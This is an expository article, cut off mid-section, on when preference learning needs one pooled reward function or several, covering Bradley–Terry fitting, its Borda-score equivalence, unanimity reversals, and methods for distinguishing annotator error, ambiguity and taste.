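# Choosing Between One Reward Function and Several in Preference Learning

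## What a single reward function learns when people disagree

Preference learning trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward function, usually a separate neural network, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

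Developers usually fit a single reward function, called a pooled reward, to everyone's choices without regard to who made them. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that this approach assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that conflicting choices are noisy readings of one shared truth. That assumption is reasonable for the boiling point of water, but much less so for the first sentence of a short story. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators agree 63–73% of the time across three standard datasets, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Some of the disagreement comes from error or unclear instructions, and some from differences in taste.

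A developer therefore has to decide whether one pooled reward will do, or whether to fit several. Two separate needs can justify several.

The first is that users, the people the finished model serves, differ from one another. They may also differ from the annotators. If one reader loves a plain first sentence and another loves an ornate one, no single opening to a story will delight them both. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes that each type of person has their own reward function, with personal weights on shared features, and tries to infer a new person's weights from a handful of their choices.

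The other need, for variety, arises even with a single user. Somebody who asks for ten openings does not want the same opening ten times, even if it is the one they would score highest. Neither need implies the other, since people with identical tastes might all want variety, and people with clashing tastes might each be content with the same answer every day.

### Criteria, rewards and policies

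Developers also use several rewards for a third purpose, which has little to do with either need: scoring separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), on automated feedback for essays, gives a typical formula. A rubric has k yes-or-no items. Item j carries a positive weight w_j, and c_j equals 1 if the response meets the item and 0 if it does not. The reward is

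(w_1·c_1 + … + w_k·c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k).

A rubric gives each response a single number, however many criteria it has, and uses the same weights for everyone. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes many RLHF rewards as weighted sums of this kind, over criteria such as helpfulness, truthfulness and style. It also proves that when two sets of weights favour different responses, a model trained hard enough on the first set does worse under the second than a system that picks responses afterwards using the second set. So criteria can meet the first need only if the weights can differ between people.

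Separating criteria can help even when annotators have the same preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used a dataset in which half the comparisons recorded which response was more helpful and half recorded which was more harmless. They fitted one reward to each half and one to the mixture, with no record of which question the annotator had answered. They then tested the rewards on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer. The harmlessness reward scored the harmful response above the safe one on 3.7% of the prompts, the helpfulness reward on 52.4%, and the mixed reward on 25.1%. But the harmlessness reward was no better than chance at predicting annotators' judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts, matching them 49.5% of the time, against 68.2% for the mixed reward. The problem here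 came from combining answers to two different questions, so recording which question was asked would have fixed it without any model of how annotators' preferences differ.

The number of rewards need not match the number of policies, because several rewards can train a single policy. A policy is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first trains a small network that outputs only integers, using two reward functions that contradict each other. It then applies the approach to mathematics problems with four reward functions, each of which rewards only correct answers within its own target length. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes another method, "rewarded soup", which blends the parameters of separately specialised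 networks into a single network.

A single policy that gives several responses a decent probability suits one user who wants variety. When users want different things, the behaviour needs to depend on the user, either through separate policies or through one policy that takes information about the user as an input. Without that information, a single policy that chooses between bare and lavish openings with equal probability gives each reader the wrong one half the time.

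Several reward functions can also unintentionally act as one, depending on how training uses them. Suppose a problem has five correct answers, and each has a reward function that assigns 1 to that answer alone. Their sum assigns 1 to any correct answer, so a policy that always gives the same correct answer gets the maximum reward. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* makes this point about its own set-up.

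### The training pipeline

The first step is to collect comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-documented early case, InstructGPT, which OpenAI built with about 40 contractors. Each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. Each ranking gave a comparison for every pair of responses, so ranking nine responses gave 36 comparisons. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split the contractors into five groups, fitted rewards on four groups and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the groups used for training to 69.6% on the held-out group. This suggests that the rewards generalize to other contractors who passed the same screening test, but it is little evidence about anyone else. Ouyang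 and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers.

The second step fits the reward. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for two responses, and r(x, y) for the score of y. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that

probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

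where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only gaps matter. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that training eventually produces.

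Developers choose the reward function that makes the recorded picks most probable. If y⁺ is the response the annotator picked and y⁻ the one they passed over, that means minimising the average over all comparisons of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

This quantity is the Bradley–Terry loss, which has no variable for the annotator. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward function "hidden context", and their main example is the annotator's identity.

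In the third step the developer trains the language model against the fitted reward. Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for the base policy, the model as it stood before. The goal is to maximise

average reward − (1/b) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they part. The penalty is there because the reward function is only trustworthy for responses like those it was fitted on, and because without it the policy tends to settle on a few high-scoring answers. The number b is the optimisation strength: a large b makes the penalty cheap and lets the policy move far in pursuit of reward. (Rafailov and colleagues write the coefficient as β where 1/b stands here, so their β is large when b is small.)

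The best possible policy has an exact formula:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(b · r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call the policy on the right π*. A line of algebra turns the objective for a given prompt into (1/b) · (log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*)). The policy affects only the second term, and that term is best when π equals π*. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows the direction of travel. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

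Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, as (1/b) · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They put that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trained the policy directly. Their method, DPO, has no separate reward network, but the policy still contains a pooled reward.

### The pooled reward and the Borda score

If data are unlimited and the reward function can give each response any score, training with the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons from people who disagree ranks responses by Borda score. A response's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn alternative. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the voting rule in the eighteenth century.

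The proof is short. Fix the prompt and write P(y, z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z. Take the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the score r(y). Up to a positive factor it is the average, over randomly drawn alternatives z, of

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z).

At the minimum this is zero for every y, so the model's predicted average win rate for y equals y's actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. The predicted average strictly increases with r(y) when the other scores are fixed. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual win rates back to Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF with a small extra term in the loss, which guarantees that a minimum exists, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*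 (2025) gives a version without that term.

Combined with the formula for the best policy, this means that the higher a response's Borda score, the larger the factor by which training multiplies its probability. Training therefore acts as a voting rule, even if no one on the project intended it to. According to Halpern and colleagues, this rule favours broadly acceptable responses over responses that some people love and others can't stand. It also counts wins without considering how much each one matters to the person who chose it, so it ignores how much overruled users lose.

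### Three openings

For example, a prompt might ask for the opening of a story, with three candidates: a plain one (P), a moderately ornate one (M) and an ornate one (O). The annotators rank them as follows.

| Share of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | P | M | O |
| 40% | O | M | P |
| 10% | M | P | O |
| 10% | M | O | P |

M beats P by 60 to 40, because the ornate camp and M's admirers all prefer it to P. By the same reasoning, M beats O by 60 to 40. P and O tie. The Borda scores, leaving out comparisons of an opening with itself, are 0.60 for M and 0.45 each for P and O.

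With P's reward set to 0, the Bradley–Terry formula gives O a reward of 0 as well, because the two tie. M's reward r must satisfy σ(r) = 0.6, so r = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. M therefore gets the highest reward, although 80% of the annotators prefer another opening. If the base policy gives each opening a probability of one third, the best policy raises M to 43% at b = 1 and to 97% at b = 10, where almost no variety remains.

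The reward function also fits the data exactly, predicting the recorded splits of 60/40, 60/40 and 50/50. No other reward function could fit them better, so a developer who checked the fit would find nothing wrong.

Annotators who all share the same preferences could produce the same three splits and the same fitted rewards. Each would slightly prefer M and be indifferent between P and O, with picks that vary from one moment to the next as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. M is the right answer for this group, but it is most people's second choice in the divided group. The pooled percentages are the same in both cases, so a good fit is no evidence that people agree. Telling the groups apart would take several picks from the same person. In the divided group, everyone who prefers P to M also prefers P to O, while in the group with shared preferences, a pick of P over M doesn't help predict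 the same person's next pick. Developers also can't count on real reward networks to show disagreement through narrow gaps in score. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that these networks separate the two responses about as widely on contested pairs as on agreed ones.

M beats each rival head to head, so many rules besides Borda choose it too. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before fitting. That changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, and M wins both of its contests. They also describe Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no scalar reward and looks for the policy that does best in direct comparison with any rival policy. Without regularisation, it also puts all its probability on M. A cleverer way of pooling preferences will not give the plain camp its plain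 opening, so any fault lies in asking for one answer for everybody.

### How a limited reward function can reverse a unanimous preference

A pooled reward function that can score each response independently respects unanimity. If every annotator prefers y to y′, then y has the higher Borda score and so the higher reward. Real reward functions can't score each response independently. They compute scores from features of the text, which lets them score responses nobody has compared but also means that changing the score of one response changes the scores of others.

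*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, a linear reward, which scores each response by a weighted sum of its feature values. It proves that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a wide family of similar losses, can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

A small example modelled on their construction shows how. Four openings have these values for ornament and clarity: A (2, 1), B (1, 1), C (0, 0) and D (−0.01, 0.005). D is therefore slightly less ornate and slightly clearer than C. Of the annotators, 60% like both qualities but weigh clarity three times as heavily as ornament, so they rank the openings A, B, D, C. The other 40% care only about avoiding ornament and rank them D, C, B, A. The two groups disagree on every pair except C and D, where everyone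 prefers D. Yet the best-fitting linear reward has weights of about 0.19 on ornament and 0.13 on clarity, which score D below C.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives the clearest account of why. The annotators split 60/40 on the five contested pairs, so the loss rises if the reward gap on any of them grows much beyond 0.405, which keeps the weights small. Ranking D above C would take a clarity weight more than twice the ornament weight, which would worsen the fit on the contested pairs. It would also gain almost nothing, because C and D have such similar features that the loss on their pair barely changes whichever ranks higher. If D differed from C ten times as much in the same direction, the lower loss on their pair would outweigh the worse fit on the others. The fitted weights would then move to about 0.02 for ornament and 0.40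 for clarity, and D would rank above C.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the same failure can occur with more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and networks with a single hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. They are more interested in criteria than in people and treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, so a reversal would mean a higher reward for a response that is worse on every principle. They also show that linear rewards respect unanimity in an idealised setting, where comparisons point equally in all directions and have the same length, which suggests that a better choice of comparison data could help. Ge and colleagues instead designed a voting rule that considers only rankings consistent with every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a fitting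 method that breaks unanimity less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit.

These proofs show only that a reversal can happen, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Developers often train the features along with the weights, which the linear model doesn't cover. In the example above, the reversed pair was also nearly a tie. But two responses can have similar features in a network and still differ in a way that everyone cares about, such as one wrong digit in a dose.

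The reversal matters to the choice between one reward and several because disagreement caused it. If a separate linear reward is fitted to each camp, neither reward has to fit conflicting preferences, so each can reproduce its camp's full ranking, with D above C in both. This holds only if nothing else limits the size of the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy show that under a fixed limit, even a single annotator's ranking can come out wrong.

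## Telling error, ambiguity and taste apart

Suppose annotators split 60/40 on a pair of responses. Some of them may have missed a mistake. They may have read an ambiguous prompt in two different ways and picked the response that fit their reading. Or they may all have understood the task and wanted different things. Only a lasting difference in what people want gives a developer reason to fit different rewards for different people, so it is worth finding out why annotators disagree before choosing a model.

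### What annotators disagree about

The most detailed evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences*, which examines two datasets made up mainly of real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators compared each pair and could call a tie or mark their preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators each. They scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the study treats a one-point gap as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

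A pair counts as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. This applies to 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. If the definition requires a significant preference on both sides, the shares are 11% and 15%, so HelpSteer2 has a smaller share of divided pairs but a larger share of strongly divided ones. The study also reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This measure of agreement counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, and it is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.

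To find the causes of disagreement, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that the categories worked. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so each column below adds up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
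| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one underspecified prompt, the user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model described itself as a server, while in the other it displayed a command line and asked what to do next. A question about whether gold or silver makes the better gift got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. A request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" produced two nonsense poems, and it is hard to see what besides taste could decide between them.

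*Diverging Preferences* concludes that individual preferences, rather than annotator errors, explain most of the disagreement, with factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influencing over 75% of cases. The evidence for this is a little weaker than it looks. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the responses, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently. No category covers inattentive annotators, and the researchers could hardly have identified them by reading the pairs afterwards. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a difference of this kind can usually be found to explain a careless choice. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). The table does show that most divided pairs contain something people could reasonably disagree about, so disagreement shouldn't be treated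 as all noise by default.

### Several good answers, or no real difference

An even split can also mean that the choice between two responses matters little. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompts that have several good answers from pairs of responses that paraphrase each other. If two responses are paraphrases, nobody loses much whichever one the model gives, and there is no difference in taste to preserve.

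Padmakumar and colleagues had three annotators sort 150 pairs of responses, 25 from each of six datasets, and estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response. They then compared the average estimates with the predictions of a reward model that was popular at the time. The correlation was 0.802 for the 44 pairs whose prompt had a single correct answer, but only 0.572 for the 106 pairs whose prompt had several. It was almost the same for the 26 pairs of paraphrases (0.631) as for the rest (0.640), and the reward model's average error was smaller on the paraphrases. The study therefore supports the claim that reward models do badly when there are several good answers, but not the claim that they do badly on paraphrases. Some of the gap between single-answer and several-answer prompts may also come from the annotators, since it is presumably harder to guess how people would vote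 on a poem than on the answer to a sum.

Padmakumar and colleagues tried a repair that doesn't need new human data. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B judge every training pair ten times and turned the votes into a margin m. If k of the n votes favour one response,

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2),

so a 5–5 split gives 0, an 8–2 split gives 0.6 and a unanimous vote gives 1. They then changed the Bradley–Terry loss to −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m), which pushes the scores further apart on pairs where the votes agree. The correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several good answers and hardly moved on the others. The result is still a pooled reward, though one that better reflects how contested a pair is. Ten samples from one language model are also a doubtful stand-in for ten people, and Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for using them this way is mixed.

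Knowing that a prompt has several good answers doesn't settle whether readers want different answers from one another or each want variety.

### Reward functions that predict disagreement

Hiring several annotators per pair is expensive, so a reward function that could flag the pairs likely to divide people would be useful, but ordinary reward functions can't do this. *Diverging Preferences* tested several, trained from a small Llama model, on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One was trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores, aggregated across annotators. On average, it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 points apart when they had significant preferences in both directions, and 0.86 points apart when most of them called a tie.

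The study measures detection with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen divided pair a higher score for dividedness than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. With a small reward gap as the sign of a divided pair, a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to majority verdicts scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Fitting it to every annotator's choice still gave scores below 0.5 (0.438 and 0.489). A larger model didn't help either, as a public reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.400 on MultiPref.

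A distributional reward model gives each response a spread of scores instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this approach, which they call distributional preference learning. In one version, a response y has an average score μ and a standard deviation s, and

probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ = Φ((μ − μ′) / √(s² + s′²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread suggests hidden context, an influence that the reward function can't see. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise this with r², the share of the variation in scores that differences between the responses account for. On their mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the method detected the conflict unaided. Penalising responses with wide spreads then greatly reduced how often the reward favoured a jailbroken response.

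However, the formula predicts a 50/50 split whenever two responses have the same average score, whatever their spreads, so we can't tell from a 50/50 split how strongly people feel. The plain opening P and the ornate opening O are such a pair. *Diverging Preferences* gets more information by fitting the model to all the labels on each pair, including ties and strengths of preference. Its version treats a score difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Training brings the predicted share of each label close to the recorded share. Four annotators who split two against two, all with significant preferences, therefore widen the predicted spread, while four ties narrow it. The model also allows the two scores to be correlated, because someone who likes one of two similar responses will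 probably like the other.

This model flags a pair as divided when the averages are close relative to the spreads. Its AUROC on MultiPref was 0.615. On HelpSteer2 the best result, 0.648, came from a simpler design that predicts how likely a response is to get each score from 1 to 5 and flags responses that could plausibly get both a 1 and a 5. Both figures are about 0.16 above the best Bradley–Terry reward the researchers trained on the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues' version scored 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. The improved model also predicted annotators' choices on MultiPref about as accurately as the Bradley–Terry reward (66.4% against 66.3%).

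An AUROC of 0.65 means that a randomly chosen divided pair ranks above a randomly chosen agreed one about two times in three. That is good enough for deciding which pairs to send to more annotators, but not for deciding how a model should treat a particular prompt. A wide spread also doesn't show what caused it. Siththaranjan and colleagues' definition of hidden context covers both a person's identity and random noise in their judgements, and could even include the day of the week if it affects the answer. The labels in *Diverging Preferences* don't identify the cause either, because they include no repeat judgements to show whether an annotator would give the same answer again.

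Using a language model as the judge is worse still. *Diverging Preferences* found that a judge given a standard prompt picked a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and 73.8% of those on which they were divided. When people were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge picked the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On a separate set of underspecified prompts, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. A developer who trains a model to ask about ambiguous requests could therefore see its automated scores fall even as users become happier.

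### Asking the same person twice

The splits in the three-openings example could come from a group whose tastes clash or from a group that shares the same rewards but answers noisily. The simplest way to tell these groups apart is to ask each person the same question twice.

In the divided group, each person has a fixed ranking, so they give the same answer every time. In the noisy group, each person picks the moderately ornate opening M over P with probability 0.6, whatever they picked before. Someone in the noisy group who compares M and P twice gives the same answer both times with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. For P and O, that probability is 50%.

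Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give a formula that covers the cases in between. Record a pick of the first response as +1 and a pick of the second as −1. Each annotator then has a long-run average between −1 and +1. Write τ for the variance of these averages across annotators, so that τ measures lasting disagreement. Then

(chance that two different annotators disagree) − (chance that one annotator disagrees with themselves) = τ/2.

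On M against P, two people drawn from the divided group disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48), and nobody disagrees with themselves, so τ = 0.96. In the noisy group, people disagree with themselves as often as they disagree with each other, 48% of the time, so τ = 0.

Measuring τ for a single pair takes a lot of data. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, the true values lay at least 0.13 from the decision thresholds. At that distance, their worst-case guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated questions to classify one pair correctly with 95% confidence, though far fewer are often enough in practice. Because the formula is a subtraction, it also holds for averages over many pairs, so a developer can pool the repeats for a whole category, such as story openings, and estimate its lasting disagreement.

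People may also have no preference and have chosen only because the form required a choice, which repeats don't cover. All three groups in this table would split 50/50 on P against O.

| Annotators | Two people agree | One person gives the same answer twice | They choose "no preference" if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half always prefer P and half always prefer O | 50% | 100% | Never |
| Everyone has a preference that changes at random | 50% | 50% | Never |
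| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | Always |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these groups or any mixture of them. Here, μ is the share who pick the first response minus the share who pick the second, and α is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it. Anonymous choices determine μ, but they allow any α up to 1 − |μ| and any τ up to 1 − α − μ². For M against P, where μ is 0.2, τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. Repeats determine τ and a "no preference" option determines α, so a developer needs both. The proof assumes that people without a preference choose at random. If they tend to pick whichever response appears first, anonymous choices are even less informative.

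They turn this into a rule. The developer should gather more information or let the system abstain if α is high, personalise if α is low and τ is high, and treat the disagreement as noise if both are low. So far they have tested the rule only on synthetic data built to match the theory, and the developer still has to choose the thresholds.

The test also has practical weaknesses, since people may remember their earlier answer and so look more consistent than they are, and their tastes may change if the gap between questions is long. More basically, a lasting difference may not be a difference in taste. An annotator who believes the wrong date for a battle will prefer the wrong answer both times, and one who takes an ambiguous instruction literally will probably do so again. Saravanan and colleagues share this reservation and don't claim that all persistent disagreement should be preserved.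 Repeating questions can remove passing noise, but separating error, ambiguity and taste in what remains requires some knowledge of why people chose as they did.

### What different questions can reveal

Many existing datasets contain one answer per anonymous person and no repeats. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with a short example. Suppose half the population has some reward function and the other half has its exact opposite. If the first half sees a reward gap of t between two responses, the second half sees a gap of −t, and the share preferring the first response is

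½σ(t) + ½σ(−t) = ½.

Every comparison comes out even for any t, so a population split over ornament looks the same as one split over sentence length or one that doesn't care about either.

A better training loss won't help either. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about the annotators, no M-estimator can reliably recover how much the reward gap between two responses varies from user to user, even with unlimited data. M-estimators choose parameters by minimising an average loss over the data, as reward training normally does.

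Asking each person a second question can distinguish the divided group from the noisy one, even if it doesn't repeat the first. If everyone chooses between P and M, and then between P and O, 40% of the divided group pick P both times, but only 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the noisy group do.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove a general version. They assume that everyone's reward is linear in the same known features, with weights that differ between people. One comparison per person is enough to find the average weights, and therefore the response with the highest average reward, but not to find how much the weights vary around that average. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the entire distribution of weights. A single graded comparison, in which people report whether they prefer a response by more than a set amount, is also enough.

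These results assume that rewards are linear in the features and that the developer can find pairs of responses that differ in any chosen direction, such as two openings that differ only in ornament. The main proof also assumes that people always answer in line with their rewards, although Ge and colleagues extend the results for several comparisons per person to noisy answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Graded comparisons require even more control over the responses, because the size of the difference between them matters as well as its direction.

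Another option is to ask each person to pick the best of three responses. With the three openings, 40% of the divided group pick P, 20% pick M and 40% pick O. If the noisy group follows the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward, about 29% pick P, 43% pick M and 29% pick O. The two groups give identical results in every head-to-head comparison, but M's share is more than twice as large in the noisy group.

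Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 theorem in econometrics. One best-of-three choice per person is enough to identify the distribution of weights if rewards are linear in known features, the features vary enough in every direction, the distribution doesn't have too many extreme values, and people's tastes are unrelated to which prompts and responses they see. This last condition is easy to break without noticing. For example, if annotators choose their own tasks, those who love fantasy will end up judging the fantasy responses.

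Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion without linear features. They assume that people's rewards for a list of responses follow a joint normal distribution. The correlations between these rewards, such as whether people who like P tend to dislike O, let a developer predict someone's opinion of one response from their opinion of another. With three or more responses, anonymous pairwise choices never determine the correlations, but best-of-three choices do. The paper also shows that the correlations can be estimated from far fewer than all the possible triples.

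Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices only on simulated people. Each simulated person had one of three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made one choice. A method then sorted the people into types and trained a policy for each type. For each of the two opposite personalities, the best policy predicted choices with 58.4% accuracy after learning from three-way choices, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% after learning from two-way choices. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower with three-way choices, at 63.4% against 65.1%. Asking for the best of three therefore helped where theory predicts it should, but accuracy stayed well below the 71% to 77% reached with known types and plenty of data, and most of that gap remained.

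Three-way choices can't replace repeat questions, because they separate noise from taste only by assuming a particular form for the noise. Suppose everyone's mood varies, so that each person wants a plain opening 40% of the time, a moderate one 20% of the time and an ornate one 40% of the time. One anonymous choice per person would then give the same split as the divided group. Varied openings would serve these people better than a separate model for each person, but only repeat questions at different times would reveal that.

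Knowing how tastes are distributed is also different from knowing what a particular person wants. Chidambaram and colleagues note that recovering one person's weights from pairwise choices alone requires a number of comparisons that grows with the number of features. Methods that fit rewards to groups or individuals need fewer because they also use information from similar people.

### Running the audit

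Telling error, ambiguity and taste apart depends mostly on how the developer collects the data. The simplest step is to store a pseudonymous annotator identifier with every judgement, so that it is clear whether two answers came from the same person. Several annotators should then judge the same pairs, at least on a sample, and some should see a pair again after a few weeks with the order of the responses reversed. A hundred repeats in a category give a self-agreement rate with a standard error of about five percentage points when the true rate is near 50%. That is easily enough to separate the two extreme groups in the example, but separating 80% from 85% would take more repeats.

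The form should let people mark ties and rate how strong their preference is, and on some prompts it could ask for the best of three responses. The standard Bradley–Terry loss does not handle ties, but Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) extend the model to use them in *TODO*. (They call such data "ternary", while Chidambaram and colleagues use that word for a choice among three responses.) Response times may also be worth recording, and Halpern and colleagues cite recent work that uses them to estimate preferences.

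Annotators should also give a reason for their choice, at least when they judge pairs on which others disagreed. They could use a checklist based on the ten causes in *Diverging Preferences*, with room for a comment. People aren't always right about their own reasons, so it helps to test the common ones by editing the examples. If annotators say they split over length, researchers can shorten the longer response to match the other and ask again. If the split remains, length wasn't the main cause.

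The developer can then sort the causes of disagreement by what to do about them, starting with those that need fixing. If half the annotators missed a mistake in a response, someone should check the facts and correct the labels. If annotators contradict themselves on clear questions, the developer needs better instructions or more judgements to average.

Other disagreements arise because the prompt or the instructions are unclear. When a prompt has two readings, annotators can say which one they assumed, or the developer can rewrite the prompt and collect new judgements. Once deployed, the model can ask the user which one they meant. Disagreements about refusals are also best treated as ambiguity at first, because the annotators may have different ideas of what the model is supposed to refuse. A written policy can resolve that. Whether the policy should be the same for every user is a separate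 decision that measuring disagreement can't settle.

The disagreement left to preserve is mostly about length, format, complexity and aesthetic taste, provided that people give the same answers when asked again. Preserving it means keeping each person's choices rather than only the majority verdict. It also means keeping contested pairs, whereas the original public release of HelpSteer2 dropped its most disputed examples. Complexity is a borderline case between taste and ambiguity. A newcomer and a physicist may want quite different explanations of Schrödinger's cat, but annotators could agree if the prompt included one line about who was asking.

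Annotators disagree on many pairs for more than one reason, so the order in which the developer addresses those reasons matters. The developer should first correct any mistake, then specify which interpretation is meant and ask the annotators again, and count only the remaining disagreement as a difference in taste.

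## Where a single reward function is enough

One reward function can be enough even when people have lasting differences in what they want. It is enough when a test can check the answer, when the disagreement is mostly error, when people agree on the best response, when users state what they want in the prompt, or when everyone has to share the same answer. Halpern and colleagues observe that pooled rewards have done well in practice on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Such tasks are hard to recognise because each of these conditions can seem to hold when it doesn't.

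### Answers that a test can check

Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts a list of dates. The developer can run each response on a set of test cases and give a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. Nobody's opinion affects the result, so the reward doesn't need to be personalised. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (2025), which builds personalised rewards, also distinguishes subjective preferences from tasks with objective answers, such as mathematics.

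Programs may differ in structure and syntax as long as they all give the correct result, as Dhingra (2026) notes in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a framework for judging when variation in a model's output is good or bad. In theory, a pass-or-fail reward preserves the base policy's variety among passing programs, because the formula for the best policy multiplies each one's probability by the same factor. If the base policy writes a loop twice as often as it calls a built-in sort, and both pass, the trained policy does too, however large the optimisation strength b is.

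A question can have more than one correct answer and still be checkable. Dhingra's example is "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" Joe Biden is correct for the days before 20 January, and Donald Trump is correct for the rest of the year. A test that accepts only one name would penalise a correct response, but improving the test fixes this without a second reward function.

Tests that cover only part of what users care about are a more serious problem. A beginner may want a comment on every line of the sorting function, while an experienced programmer wants four lines and no comments. Both versions pass the tests, so they earn the same reward. A single reward is enough for correctness here, but not for the qualities users disagree about.

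### Disagreement that comes from error

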